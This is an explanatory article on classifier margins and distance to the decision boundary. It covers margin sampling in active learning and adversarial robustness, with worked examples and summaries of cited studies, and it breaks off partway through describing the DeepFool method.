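# Distance to the decision boundary as a sign of fragile predictions: margins in active learning and robustness

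## Decision boundaries, margins and fragile predictions

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, an email or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own predicted class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. A small change to an input may change its predicted class if the input is near the boundary, but not if it is deep inside a region. An input's distance to the boundary is called its margin. In active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label, a small margin marks an example worth labeling. In robustness research, it marks a fragile prediction, one that a small change to the input or the model would alter.

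"Margin" refers to several quantities, which can rank the same predictions differently. People also draw at least four conclusions from a small margin, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Scores, probabilities and ties

Most classifiers do not produce a class directly. They compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest one. In a neural network this raw score is the logit. The network usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

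p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the order of the classes, so the logits and the probabilities give the same prediction. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to every logit doesn't change them. With two classes, a gap of 0 gives each class 50%, and a gap of 3 gives the leading class about 95%.

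*Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x for which f_i(x) = f_j(x), where f_i is the score for class i. With three or more classes, this set also includes inputs where i and j tie but another class scores higher. The predicted class changes only where the tied classes have the top score. With two classes, a single function f(x), equal to one score minus the other, is enough. Its sign determines the predicted class, and the boundary is where f(x) = 0.

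### Score margin and geometric margin

There are two natural ways to measure how close a prediction is to a tie. The score margin is how far the score is from the tie. For a classifier with logits, this is the logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The geometric margin is how far the point is from the decision boundary. When the point is the input itself, this is the input margin, which is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class, under a stated distance function.

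Computing the logit margin takes one run of the network and one subtraction. The input margin requires a search over all possible changes to the input. Elsayed and colleagues describe its exact computation as intractable for deep networks, but they consider it of more practical interest. If the nearest boundary is at distance γ, no change smaller than γ can flip the prediction, which a score margin alone does not guarantee.

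Multiplying every logit by ten shows the difference between the two margins. The highest logit is still the highest, so every input keeps its predicted class and the boundary stays where it was. Each point's input margin is therefore unchanged, but its logit margin is ten times larger. In the example above, the logits go from 2, 1 and 0 to 20, 10 and 0, and the top probability rises from 0.67 to 0.99995, even though overturning the prediction takes the same change to the input as before.

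In *CS229 Lecture Notes*, Ng and Ma (2019) point out that doubling a linear classifier's scores leaves its predictions unchanged. They call the margin measured by these scores the functional margin, and warn that one can make it arbitrarily large "without really changing anything meaningful". In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out that rescaling a neural network's scores also leaves its predictions unchanged, so the steepness of the scores need not reflect the geometry of the boundary. They define the margin without using scores, as the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the classifier puts in a different class.

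A logit margin of 3 means little unless we know how quickly the logits change as the input moves. For the same reason, comparing the raw logit margins of two different networks is close to meaningless. Ranking inputs by margin within one network may still be useful, but this needs to be tested.

Many authors also use "margin" for a quantity measured from the true class instead of the predicted one. The functional and geometric margins of Ng and Ma have a sign that depends on the true label, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) defines the logit margin as the true class's logit minus the largest of the others. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) does the same with distances, so a point on the wrong side of the boundary has a negative distance. This is convenient in training, where the labels are known. When a new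 input's label is unknown, the margin has to be measured from the predicted class, so it is zero or positive whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The term "the margin" of a classifier can be misleading, because it often means the smallest margin over the whole training set. The support vector machine, a classic linear method, chooses the boundary that makes this smallest distance as large as possible. That distance is a single value for the classifier and its training data, so flagging individual predictions requires a margin for each one.

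### Measuring a change to the input

A geometric margin depends on how the size of a change is measured, most often with one of three norms. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the features. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature. A change of (1, −2, 2) to three features has size 5 in l1, 3 in l2 and 2 in l-infinity.

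A margin is usable only if its norm is named, because in high dimensions the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) count a prediction on a small colour image as non-robust if an l-infinity change of 8/255 or less can alter it. Such a change moves no colour value by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Each image in the CIFAR-10 dataset they use has 3,072 colour values, and moving every one by the full 8/255 gives a change of 0.03 in l-infinity, 1.7 in l2 and 96 in l1.

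Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust at a point if its prediction stays the same for every change smaller than ε. The input margin is the largest ε for which this holds. Whether a prediction counts as fragile depends as much on the chosen ε as on the norm, and ideally ε is chosen because changes of about that size actually happen.

### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from a point to its decision boundary, and nearly every approximation for deep networks builds on it. The classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. The boundary f(x) = 0 is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more.

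Suppose the input moves by a step δ. The score changes by exactly w·δ, so to land on the boundary the step must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). The question is how short such a step can be. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how far a step of a given length can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p names the norm that measures the step, and q names its dual norm, which measures the weights. The l2 norm is its own dual, while l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other. Putting |f(x)| in place of |w·δ| and dividing gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Some step always attains this lower limit, so

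distance to the boundary = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form of this kind, for any norm, to build a method for separating two sets of points. In their notes, Ng and Ma derive the l2 case more visually, by moving from x straight towards the boundary, in the direction of w or against it, and solving for the distance moved.

The dual norm of w is the most that the score can change per unit of step. Under l-infinity, a step of size 1 can change every feature by 1 at once, so the score can change by the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w. Under l1, the absolute changes to the features can add up to at most 1 in a step of size 1. The score changes most when the whole step is in the feature with the largest absolute weight, so it can change by at most that absolute weight, which is the l-infinity norm of w.

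The function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 has weights (3, 4), and its score at the point (4, 2) is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10.

| Norm for the step | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Shortest step | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (2.8, 0.4) |
| l-infinity | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) | (2.57, 0.57) |
| l1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, −2.5) | (4, −0.5) |

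The three end points are different points on the line f(x) = 0. Multiplying the classifier by ten raises the score to 100 and the weights to (30, 40), but the l2 distance is still 100/50 = 2 because the factor of ten cancels.

For a single flat boundary, changing the norm changes the constant that divides every score, so the points stay in the same order. If there are several boundaries, or the boundary is curved, the choice of norm can also change which predictions look most fragile.

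### Several classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a flat boundary between each pair of them. For an input x with predicted class A, the distance to the boundary with a rival class k is (f_A(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_A − w_k‖_q, and the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the region of class A as a polyhedron whose faces lie on the pairwise boundaries, so the shortest way out is through the nearest face. Ties for second place don't affect this distance, because any path out of the region must first reach a point where class A ties for the top score.

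The nearest face of the decision region need not belong to the runner-up. Suppose the scores for A, B and C are 5, 4 and 3, and their weights on the first feature are 2, 1.5 and −2, with no weight on anything else. The runner-up is B, and the logit margin is 1. The weights of A and B differ by only 0.5, so the distance to their tie is 1/0.5 = 2. The gap between A and C is larger, at 2, but their weights differ by 4, so the distance to their tie is only 2/4 = 0.5. Lowering the first feature by 0.5 changes the scores to 4, 3.25 and 4, so C ties with A while B is still behind.

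The last layer of a deep network is usually a linear classifier, although the network as a whole is not linear. This layer classifies the network's last internal representation of the input, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed. The formula therefore holds exactly in the space of these representations, where it gives the feature-space margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes the three versions of the margin: a difference between output values, a distance in the input space, and a distance in a hidden representation. The feature-space margin takes as little computation as the logit margin, but a short distance between two internal representations may correspond to a long distance between inputs, or the other way round.

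### Four conclusions from a small margin

Pool-based active learning starts with a small set of labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The program trains a classifier on the labelled set, scores the pool, and chooses one example or a batch for a person to label. Those examples join the labelled set, and the cycle repeats. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) formalises this process as a fixed number of labelling rounds, with a separate test set to evaluate the model. Margin sampling chooses the examples with the smallest margin, on the reasoning that the current model is least sure about them.

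That rule assumes that a label at this point would improve the model a lot. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) illustrates this with 400 points from two Gaussian distributions. A classifier trained on 30 random labels reaches an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 labels chosen for uncertainty reaches 0.9. This example somewhat overstates the benefit, because the centres of the distributions are four standard deviations apart. The best possible boundary therefore gets about 98% right, and 30 random labels would usually come much closer to that than 0.7. The gain is smaller in the survey's other example, which classifies newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. Averaged over ten splits of the data, 30 chosen labels give an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.73 for random ones. Both comparisons measure the accuracy of the retrained model, not whether the original predictions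 on the chosen examples were wrong or easy to flip.

A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are right. With two classes, a calibrated classifier is right half the time at the boundary, so the common conclusion that a prediction with a small margin is probably wrong is too strong. With ten classes the error rate can be higher, since the two leading classes might tie at 0.3 each and the prediction would be wrong 70% of the time. In the calibrated two-class case, errors do become more common as the logit margin shrinks, but networks are often not calibrated, so even that needs checking.

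Robustness researchers usually conclude from a small margin that a small change to the input would alter the prediction. An input deliberately changed in this way is an adversarial example. The conclusion is true by definition for the input margin, provided that the change is measured in the same norm as the margin. For the logit margin, it also requires an assumption about how fast the logits change with the input.

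Finally, a small margin may mean that a small change to the model would alter the prediction. Ng and Ma first illustrate the idea with a point so close to the line that a slight shift of the line would change its predicted class. A logit margin above 2ε guarantees that the prediction survives any change that moves no logit by more than ε, because at worst the top logit falls by ε and the runner-up rises by ε. A prediction with a margin below 2ε may also survive, because these two shifts need not happen together. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) proves the guarantee for a text classifier that receives the same text under different running conditions, such as a different numerical precision, and reports that the label changes it observed were concentrated at small margins. *FragileFlow* (2026) uses the same inequality for changes to the input, with the margin measured from the true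 class.

One of the last two conclusions can hold without the other. Suppose that f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 flags a machine part as faulty when the score is positive, with x₁ and x₂ as readings from two sensors. A part with readings (2, 1.1) scores 0.4 and lies 0.08 from the boundary in l2. If both sensors read 0.1 too low, the score drops to −0.3 and the part passes inspection. If retraining moves the constant from −10 to −10.5, the score drops to −0.1 and the part also passes. If f is multiplied by ten, the sensor error still flips the prediction, but a shift of 0.5 in the constant no longer does, because the score is now 4. Whether the larger margin helps in practice depends on the kind of change. Rounding errors, for example, tend to grow with the size of the numbers, so ε grows along with the margin.

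If the part at (2, 1.1) really is faulty, the prediction is what *FragileFlow* calls "correct-but-fragile". Now suppose a sound part runs hot for some harmless reason and has readings (4, 2). The classifier flags it with a score of 10. Both readings would have to fall by 1.43 to remove the flag, and the retrained classifier still gives the part a score of 9.5. This prediction is wrong but stable, and an inspector who reviews the smallest margins first would reach it late, if at all.

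## Active learning: asking for labels near the boundary

A classifier with only one number to learn is the easiest case for checking whether a label near the decision boundary is more useful than a label elsewhere.

### Searching for a threshold

Suppose 1,000 points lie at equal intervals along a line. Points to the left of some threshold belong to class A, and points to the right belong to class B. The threshold can be in any of the 999 gaps between points or at either end, which makes 1,001 possible places. A label for the middle point rules out about half of them. If the label is A, the threshold is further right, and the next query goes to the middle of the right half. Each answer roughly halves the number of places left, and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, so about ten queries locate the threshold.

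Margin sampling carries out this search without any special instructions. Once the program has a label from each class, it puts the boundary halfway between the rightmost known A and the leftmost known B. The unlabelled point with the smallest margin is then the one closest to the middle of the gap.

Ten random labels do much worse, leaving about 165 points undecided on average if every position of the threshold is equally likely. Locating an interior threshold exactly requires labels for the nearest point on each side of it, and random sampling takes about 670 labels on average to include both.

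Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, report that to reach an error rate of ε on this problem, random sampling needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, while margin sampling needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). If the program instead chooses points by their distance to the true threshold, a handful of labels is enough, however small ε is, because it only has to label the nearest points until it has one from each class. Their main result is that when there are many features, a better boundary does not always lead to better queries, even though this example suggests it would.

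### Halving the set of possible classifiers

Tong and Koller (2001) extended the halving argument to support vector machines in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*. Their argument uses the version space, the set of all classifiers that agree with every label so far. On the line, this is the set of places where the threshold could still be.

For a linear classifier that computes w·x, with its boundary through the origin, only the direction of the weight vector w affects the predictions, so each classifier can be represented as a point on a sphere. A labelled input x rules out the half of the sphere where w puts x in the wrong class. The classifiers that remain after all the labels so far form the version space. An unlabelled input x can divide this space along the points where w·x = 0, and its label determines which side remains. The best input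 to query is the one whose dividing line passes through the middle of the version space.

The margin helps to find that input. If the weight vector w and the input x both have length 1, |w·x| is the distance from x to the classifier's boundary. It is also the distance from w to the cut that x makes, because swapping w and x doesn't change the formula. A support vector machine picks the w that is as far as possible from the cuts of the labelled examples, so w is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. The unlabelled input with the smallest margin makes the cut closest to this centre, so either label removes roughly half of the version space.

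If the version space is long and thin, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it can be far from the middle, and a cut through that centre may remove only a small piece. The argument also assumes that inputs have equal length, some linear classifier gets every example right, and no label is wrong.

Halving the version space also narrows down the weights less when there are many features. On a line, halving the volume halves the width, but a sphere of weight vectors with 1,000 features has 999 dimensions, so halving the width in all of them takes about 999 halvings of the volume. A hundred queries that each halved the volume would reduce the typical width by only 7%.

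### The label-saving bound and its assumptions

Balcan, Broder and Zhang proved in 2007 that a form of margin sampling keeps the logarithmic rate for linear classifiers with more than one feature. The number of labels needed to reach error ε grows with log(1/ε), up to smaller factors, instead of with 1/ε. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the number of labels needed under random sampling by a hundred but only doubles log(1/ε).

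The number of labels needed still grows with the number of features d. A label with two possible values gives at most one bit of information, and the number of noticeably different linear classifiers grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d − 1). Any method of choosing queries therefore needs at least on the order of d × log(1/ε) labels.

*Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions of the 2007 result. The inputs come from the unit ball, and the classifiers are linear separators through its centre. The program requests labels in batches whose sizes depend on thresholds set in advance, so the bound does not cover the usual practice of labelling a fixed number of inputs with the smallest margins. The original analysis also assumed that the inputs are distributed uniformly over the ball. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*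 (2012) extends the analysis to log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian, and proves that the algorithm needs exponentially fewer labels than any method that learns from random examples.

Conditions like these rule out some awkward cases. For example, if 1,000 points lie on a circle and any straight line can be the boundary, then for each point there is a line that separates it from the other 999. If the true boundary is one of these lines, each label from the majority class eliminates just one of them, and the program may have to label nearly every point before it finds the one in the other class. *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption* (2011) shows that even a large margin, or gap between the classes, cannot by itself guarantee a uniform saving over random sampling.

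### Three scores for uncertainty

Margin sampling is one kind of uncertainty sampling, which asks for labels where the model's prediction is least certain. Least confidence and entropy are the other common kinds. If p₁ is the highest predicted probability and p₂ the second highest, the three scores are:

- least confidence: 1 − p₁, choosing the largest
- margin: p₁ − p₂, choosing the smallest
- entropy: −Σ p log p over all classes, choosing the largest

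With two classes, all three put the examples in the same order. With three classes they can disagree, as in these two predictions:

| Score | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Example chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | second |
| Margin | 0.01 | 0.10 | first |
| Entropy (natural log) | 0.74 | 1.09 | second |

The first prediction is almost a tie between the top two classes, so its scores place it close to the decision boundary. The second is further from a tie but spreads its probability more evenly. Least confidence and entropy rank it as more uncertain because they measure doubt over all the classes. Of the three measures, only the margin always reaches its extreme value exactly at the boundary.

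The margin here is the difference between the two highest class probabilities, p₁ and p₂, which is how most active learning studies compute it. Ranking by the logit margin can order examples differently, because the logit margin is the logarithm of the ratio p₁/p₂. For (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the difference is 0.10 and the logit margin is 0.29. For (0.55, 0.43, 0.02), the difference rises to 0.12 but the logit margin falls to 0.25.

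### Noisy labels

The halving argument fails when labels can be wrong, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the right classifier. If each of ten answers in the search for a threshold has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. In many problems, labels are least reliable near the boundary because the classes overlap there.

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, copes better with an odd label because it fits its weights to all the labels together. One such label shifts the boundary without ruling out any other boundary. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, worked out how much labeling margin sampling saves with logistic regression. They define data efficiency as the number of labels needed to reach a given error when points are picked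 at random, divided by the number needed when margin sampling picks them.

The information that one label gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two classes. At the boundary p is 1/2, and p(1 − p) takes its largest value, 1/4. A random label gives the average of p(1 − p) over all inputs, so

data efficiency ≈ (1/4) / average of p(1 − p)

A calibrated classifier is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The product p(1 − p) is this smaller number times the larger one, which is between 1/2 and 1. The average of p(1 − p) is therefore between half the error rate and the full error rate, which gives

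1/(4 × error) < data efficiency < 1/(2 × error)

Here "error" means the error rate that logistic regression would reach with unlimited labels. When it is 5%, each actively chosen label is worth 5 to 10 random ones, but at 25% it is worth only 1 to 2, so active learning may bring no gain. Intuitively, when the classes barely overlap, random sampling uses nearly all its labels on points that the model already classifies with confidence.

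The formula applies in the limit of very many labels, to a two-stage version of the method that fits a first boundary to random examples and then samples mostly around it. It assumes that the distribution is symmetric across the boundary, and that an input's distance from the boundary is independent of its position along it. Mussmann and Liang's simulations suggest that realistic budgets fall short of the limit. With two Gaussian classes whose centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart, even the best boundary has an error of 21%. The formula gives a data efficiency between 1.2 and 2.4, but the simulated efficiency never reached 1.1. At 4.6 standard deviations, the best error is 1.1% and the formula gives 23 to 47. In the simulation, about 200 chosen labels matched 1,000 random ones, an efficiency of about 5, which was still rising.

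The predicted pattern appears in real data. Mussmann and Liang compared margin sampling with random sampling on 21 two-class datasets, starting each method with 100 random labels and allowing 1,000 in total. Data efficiency had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the error rate, and a rank correlation of 0.67. The rank correlation is the safer figure because they capped the inverse error of three nearly error-free datasets at 50. Wherever the error was below 10%, margin sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling.

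### Outliers, poor starts and redundant batches

A small margin can also mark an example that the model will never learn. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. They ran five models on four datasets with several selection methods, including least confidence and entropy. None of the methods reliably beat random sampling, and some did worse.

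To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct answer for each example during training. In these datasets, the probability was low and hardly changed for 25 to 30% of the examples. They inspected a sample of 100 of these, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups, such as questions that require outside knowledge or reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"). They call these groups collective outliers. The models stayed uncertain about these examples no matter how many labels were added, so the selection methods kept choosing them.

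They did not test margin sampling, but it probably has the same weakness, because the difference p₁ − p₂ cannot exceed p₁. If a model has 3,130 possible answers and gives none of them more than 2%, its margin is at most 0.02, so the question will be among the first selected for labeling.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, targeting outliers, the selection methods became two to three times as label-efficient as random sampling. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. These results support their diagnosis, but hard examples made up at most 30% of the pool, so at least two-fifths of the removed half were not hard examples. Removing outliers this way is also impractical because finding them requires labels for the entire pool.

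A poor first boundary causes a different problem. Suppose that on the line of 1,000 points, class A covers points 1 to 400, class B covers 401 to 900, and class A returns from 901 onwards. A program that starts with labels for points 100 and 800 puts its threshold at 450, then moves it towards 400 and keeps requesting labels near there. It would request hundreds of labels before it got near 900, and until then it would misclassify the last hundred points. Random sampling would probably hit one of them within its first ten or twenty labels.

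Researchers call this the cold start problem. Bahri and colleagues suspect it explains why Munjal and colleagues found in 2022 that none of the many methods they tried on three image benchmarks did meaningfully better than random sampling. Those networks began with few labels and no pre-training. A cold start can't explain the failures in visual question answering, though, because the selection methods there did no better than random even when half of the pool was already labelled.

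Large batches waste labels even when the boundary is good. If the program requests ten labels at once on the original line, the ten points with the smallest margins are neighbours in the middle. Labelling all ten gives little more information than labelling one, and about 495 points remain undecided. Ten evenly spaced labels would leave about 90. Many methods therefore combine the margin with a measure of diversity. Bahri and colleagues describe one called Cluster-Margin, which groups the pool into clusters and then takes low-margin examples from different clusters in turn. Cluster-Margin was designed for batches of 100,000 to a million. The problem may be minor for smaller batches, because the model is retrained often and each round of labels can inform the choice of the next.

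*Robust Deep Active Learning via Distance-Measured Data Mixing and Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 that uses least confidence to add 1,000 images per round. Taking the 1,000 images the model was least confident about gave an accuracy of 83.5%. Skipping the first 300 and taking the next 1,000 gave 84.11% and covered the data more evenly. This is weak evidence that the most uncertain examples are the wrong ones to label, because the gain is only about 0.6 percentage points and the experiment was meant to motivate the paper's own method.

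### Why the true boundary can be a bad guide

Margin sampling can fail for reasons other than noise, outliers and poor starts. Țifrea and colleagues proved that when there are many more features than labels, it can do worse than random sampling even if the labels are clean and the boundary is accurate.

Their setting favours active learning. Each input has d features, and its label y, +1 or −1, is always the sign of the first feature. The other d − 1 features are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true boundary is where the first feature is zero, and a point's signal is its distance from that boundary. The program knows the true boundary. Apart from a small random starting set, it labels the points in the pool with the smallest signal, then trains logistic regression on the n labelled points.

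With more features than labels, some linear classifier always classifies the whole training set correctly. In that case, logistic regression trained long enough by gradient descent approaches the separator that a support vector machine would find. The proof compares the separators that result from the two ways of choosing points.

The classifier's error depends on α, the size of its noise weights relative to its signal weight. Rescaling the weights does not change the predictions, so if the signal weight is positive, the weights can be written as (1, αv), where v is a unit vector in the space of noise features. For a new point with signal s, the score in favour of the correct class is s + αg, where g is a standard normal variable. The classifier is wrong when g < −s/α. This is more likely for larger α, whatever the value of s, so the sampling method that gives the larger α also gives the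 larger error.

**What determines α.** If d is much larger than n, then with high probability all the labelled points end up at the same distance γ from the trained boundary. Let m be their average signal, and let a be the average of y(v·x̃), where x̃ stands for a point's noise features. So a measures how well the direction v happens to separate the labelled points by noise alone. Averaging the distances gives

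γ = (m + αa) / √(1 + α²)

This is largest when α = a/m, which gives γ = √(m² + a²). Strictly, the trained classifier maximises the smallest distance, whereas this step maximises the average. The two give the same result if all labelled points have the same signal, and nearly the same result if d is much larger than n.

**The noise term is about the same for both.** The average of n noise vectors has a length of about √((d − 1)/n), and no direction v can make a larger than that. There is also a lower limit. Results on the singular values of random matrices show that some direction separates the labelled points by noise alone, with a margin of at least √((d − 1)/n) − 1 − t. The number t is an allowance for bad luck, and a larger t makes the statement more certain. The trained separator must have a margin at least as large as this noise-only one, so m² + a² is at least its square. Dividing by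 m and simplifying gives

(√((d − 1)/n) − 1 − t) / m − 1 ≤ α

For random sampling, the matching upper limit is roughly

α ≤ √((d − 1)/n) / m

Choosing points by their true signal does not affect this reasoning, because the choice ignores the noise features. The noise in the chosen points is as large and as random as the noise in the other points.

Under random sampling, the signal term m is close to the average signal in the population, but for points near the boundary it is much smaller by construction. Țifrea and colleagues assume a pool of more than 100,000 points, with more than 1,000 for every label, and enough points close to the boundary. Then, with probability above 0.99, every chosen point has less than 6.1% of the average signal. If the random starting set makes up 10% of the labels, m is less than a sixth of its value under random sampling.

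When d/n is large, the subtractions in the lower limit hardly matter. The numerators are then nearly equal but the denominators are not, so both α and the error are larger for the points near the boundary.

The formal guarantee holds with a probability of just under 0.9 only if there are more than 64 features per label. If the program uses an estimated boundary instead of the true one, a similar theorem holds under further conditions, including that the starting labels produce a reasonable first classifier. The limits are less severe with an estimated boundary because it is inexact, so the chosen points tend to have more signal. In the experiments, the true boundary did worse than the estimated one.

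A simpler classifier shows how large the effect can be. Its weights are the average of label times input over the labelled points. With d = 1,000 and 100 labels, each of the 999 noise weights is an average of 100 standard normal numbers, so the vector of noise weights has length about √(999/100) = 3.16. The weight on the signal is the average signal m. For a test point with signal 2, the classifier is wrong when a standard normal number falls below −2m/3.16.

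If the labelled points have an average signal of 2, this threshold is −1.27 and the error is about 10%. If their average signal is 0.2, the threshold is −0.13 and the error is about 45%, barely better than guessing. Both training sets have the same number of labels, all of them correct.

This example illustrates the proof but does not satisfy its conditions, since it has only ten features per label. Weak signals harm the averaging classifier in any number of dimensions, but they harm logistic regression only in high dimensions, where the two classifiers become alike. With few labels and many features, the noise vectors of different points are nearly perpendicular, and the best separator gives every labelled point almost equal weight. With many more labels than features, logistic regression can no longer separate the points by their noise, and points near the boundary determine its position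 precisely, as they do on the line.

Țifrea and colleagues checked the result on 15 real datasets with more than 100 features each. To imitate clean labels, they removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong. They started from six random labels and tried every budget up to one label per four features. On most datasets, random sampling won more often than margin sampling over a wide range of these budgets, and margin sampling overtook it as the budget grew. They also compared the largest gains and losses from margin sampling, and the median loss was larger than the median gain on 9 of the 15 datasets. That comparison is biased towards random sampling because it stops at the last budget for which random sampling usually wins.

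Removing the quarter or half of the pool closest to the boundary improved margin sampling a lot, which fits the theory. Without labels for the whole pool, the program can only skip the points closest to its estimated boundary, and this did not help. Margin sampling with some random queries mixed in still did worse than random sampling for many budgets.

### Benchmarks of margin sampling

Bahri and colleagues report the large comparison most favourable to margin sampling. They trained neural networks on 69 tabular datasets and compared margin sampling with random sampling and more than a dozen other methods. They ran 20 trials per dataset in each of three settings, which started with 30, 100 or 300 labels and added 10, 50 or 200 per round. They counted a method as the winner on a dataset only if the difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

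In the middle setting, after three rounds and without pre-training, margin sampling beat random sampling on all 38 datasets where the difference was significant. Among datasets with significant differences, it also beat CoreSet, which chooses examples to cover the data evenly, on all 36, and BALD, which chooses examples where several versions of the network disagree, on all 37. Pre-training the networks on unlabelled data did not change the overall pattern. Margin sampling has no settings to tune, which helps when a project can label its data only once.

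Margin sampling typically gave a relative accuracy gain of 1 to 3% over random sampling, and on 31 of the 69 datasets the two did not differ significantly. The benchmark supports margin sampling as a sensible default for tabular data more than it supports the theory's exponential reduction in labels.

The two studies of tabular data differ mainly in the number of labels per feature. Țifrea and colleagues chose datasets with many features and stopped at one label for every four features. Bahri and colleagues used a general benchmark and, in the middle setting, had 250 labels after three rounds. They also used neural networks instead of logistic regression, so the ratio may not fully explain the different results. Still, someone with a budget of 200 labels has good reason to prefer random sampling if the data has 5,000 features and to try margin sampling if it has 20.

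The best sampling method can also depend on how performance is measured. Bahri and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues, in which margin sampling did best on accuracy and random sampling did best on AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples.

### Rules that help accuracy can hurt robustness

Examples chosen to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs may not improve robustness, and vice versa. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *DRE*, compared 11 selection rules on four image datasets, training 15,105 networks in all. The rules included random sampling, margin, least confidence, entropy, CoreSet, BALD and one that picks the images needing the smallest adversarial change to alter the network's prediction. They measured robustness as the share of adversarial examples that a network still classifies correctly.

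Labelling examples near the boundary does not by itself move the boundary away from them. With ordinary training, accuracy reached 85% to nearly 100%, depending on the dataset, but robustness under the strongest attack was 0.20% or less for every selection rule.

Guo and colleagues then switched to adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered versions of the labelled images. Robustness rose substantially for all the rules, but random sampling was now significantly more robust than each of the other ten in all 180 comparisons, which covered six combinations of dataset and network and three attacks. This included CoreSet and BALD, which were among the best rules for accuracy. Least confidence and entropy were among the worst for robustness and were also less accurate than random sampling. The gap in robustness was as large as 22.5 percentage points.

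They attribute this to the rules selecting an unrepresentative part of the data. For one network trained on photographs of house numbers, they measured how far the selected images differed from the rest of the pool in entropy, margin and other scores. Rules whose selections differed more gave less robust networks, with an average correlation of −0.65 for entropy and −0.56 for margin. With only 11 rules at each stage, this can't establish the cause. Another possibility is that adversarial training pushes images with small margins across the boundary, so a training set full of them gives the network conflicting requirements.

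Guo and colleagues tested their explanation with a sampling rule based on it, called DRE. The rule divides the pool into bands by entropy and draws at random from each band in proportion to its size, so that the sample includes both confident and uncertain predictions. At the end of training, models trained with DRE were 0.75 to 3.84 percentage points more robust than those trained with random sampling on five of the six combinations, and 0.39 points less robust on the sixth.

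## Measuring the distance to the boundary in a deep network

Most of the active learning studies above rank examples by predicted probabilities, which take a single run of the network to compute. The input margin takes much more work, because the boundary of a deep network is curved or made of many flat pieces, and the formula for the distance to a single flat boundary no longer applies.

### Why the exact distance is out of reach

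Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear function, and the nearest point where two classes tie is easy to find. But that answer holds only for inputs that produce the same pattern of zero and nonzero units. A network with 20 units can have up to 2^20 patterns, or about a million, and one with 1,000 units can have up to about 10^301. An exact method has to search each pattern or prove that it can skip it.

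Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the smallest change to an input that alters the network's prediction is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every network, and the worst cases quickly become too slow to solve as networks grow.

Researchers therefore find upper and lower bounds on the distance. If a change of size 0.8 alters the predicted class, the input margin is at most 0.8. If someone proves that no change smaller than 0.3 alters it, the margin is at least 0.3, and 0.3 is called a certified radius. A failed search for a change smaller than 0.5 doesn't prove that the margin is at least 0.5, because the search may have missed one.

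### DeepFool

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, finds an upper bound by applying the linear formula repeatedly:

1. At the current point, compute the gap between the score of the original class and the score of each rival. Also compute the gradient of each gap, which shows how quickly the gap changes as each feature changes.
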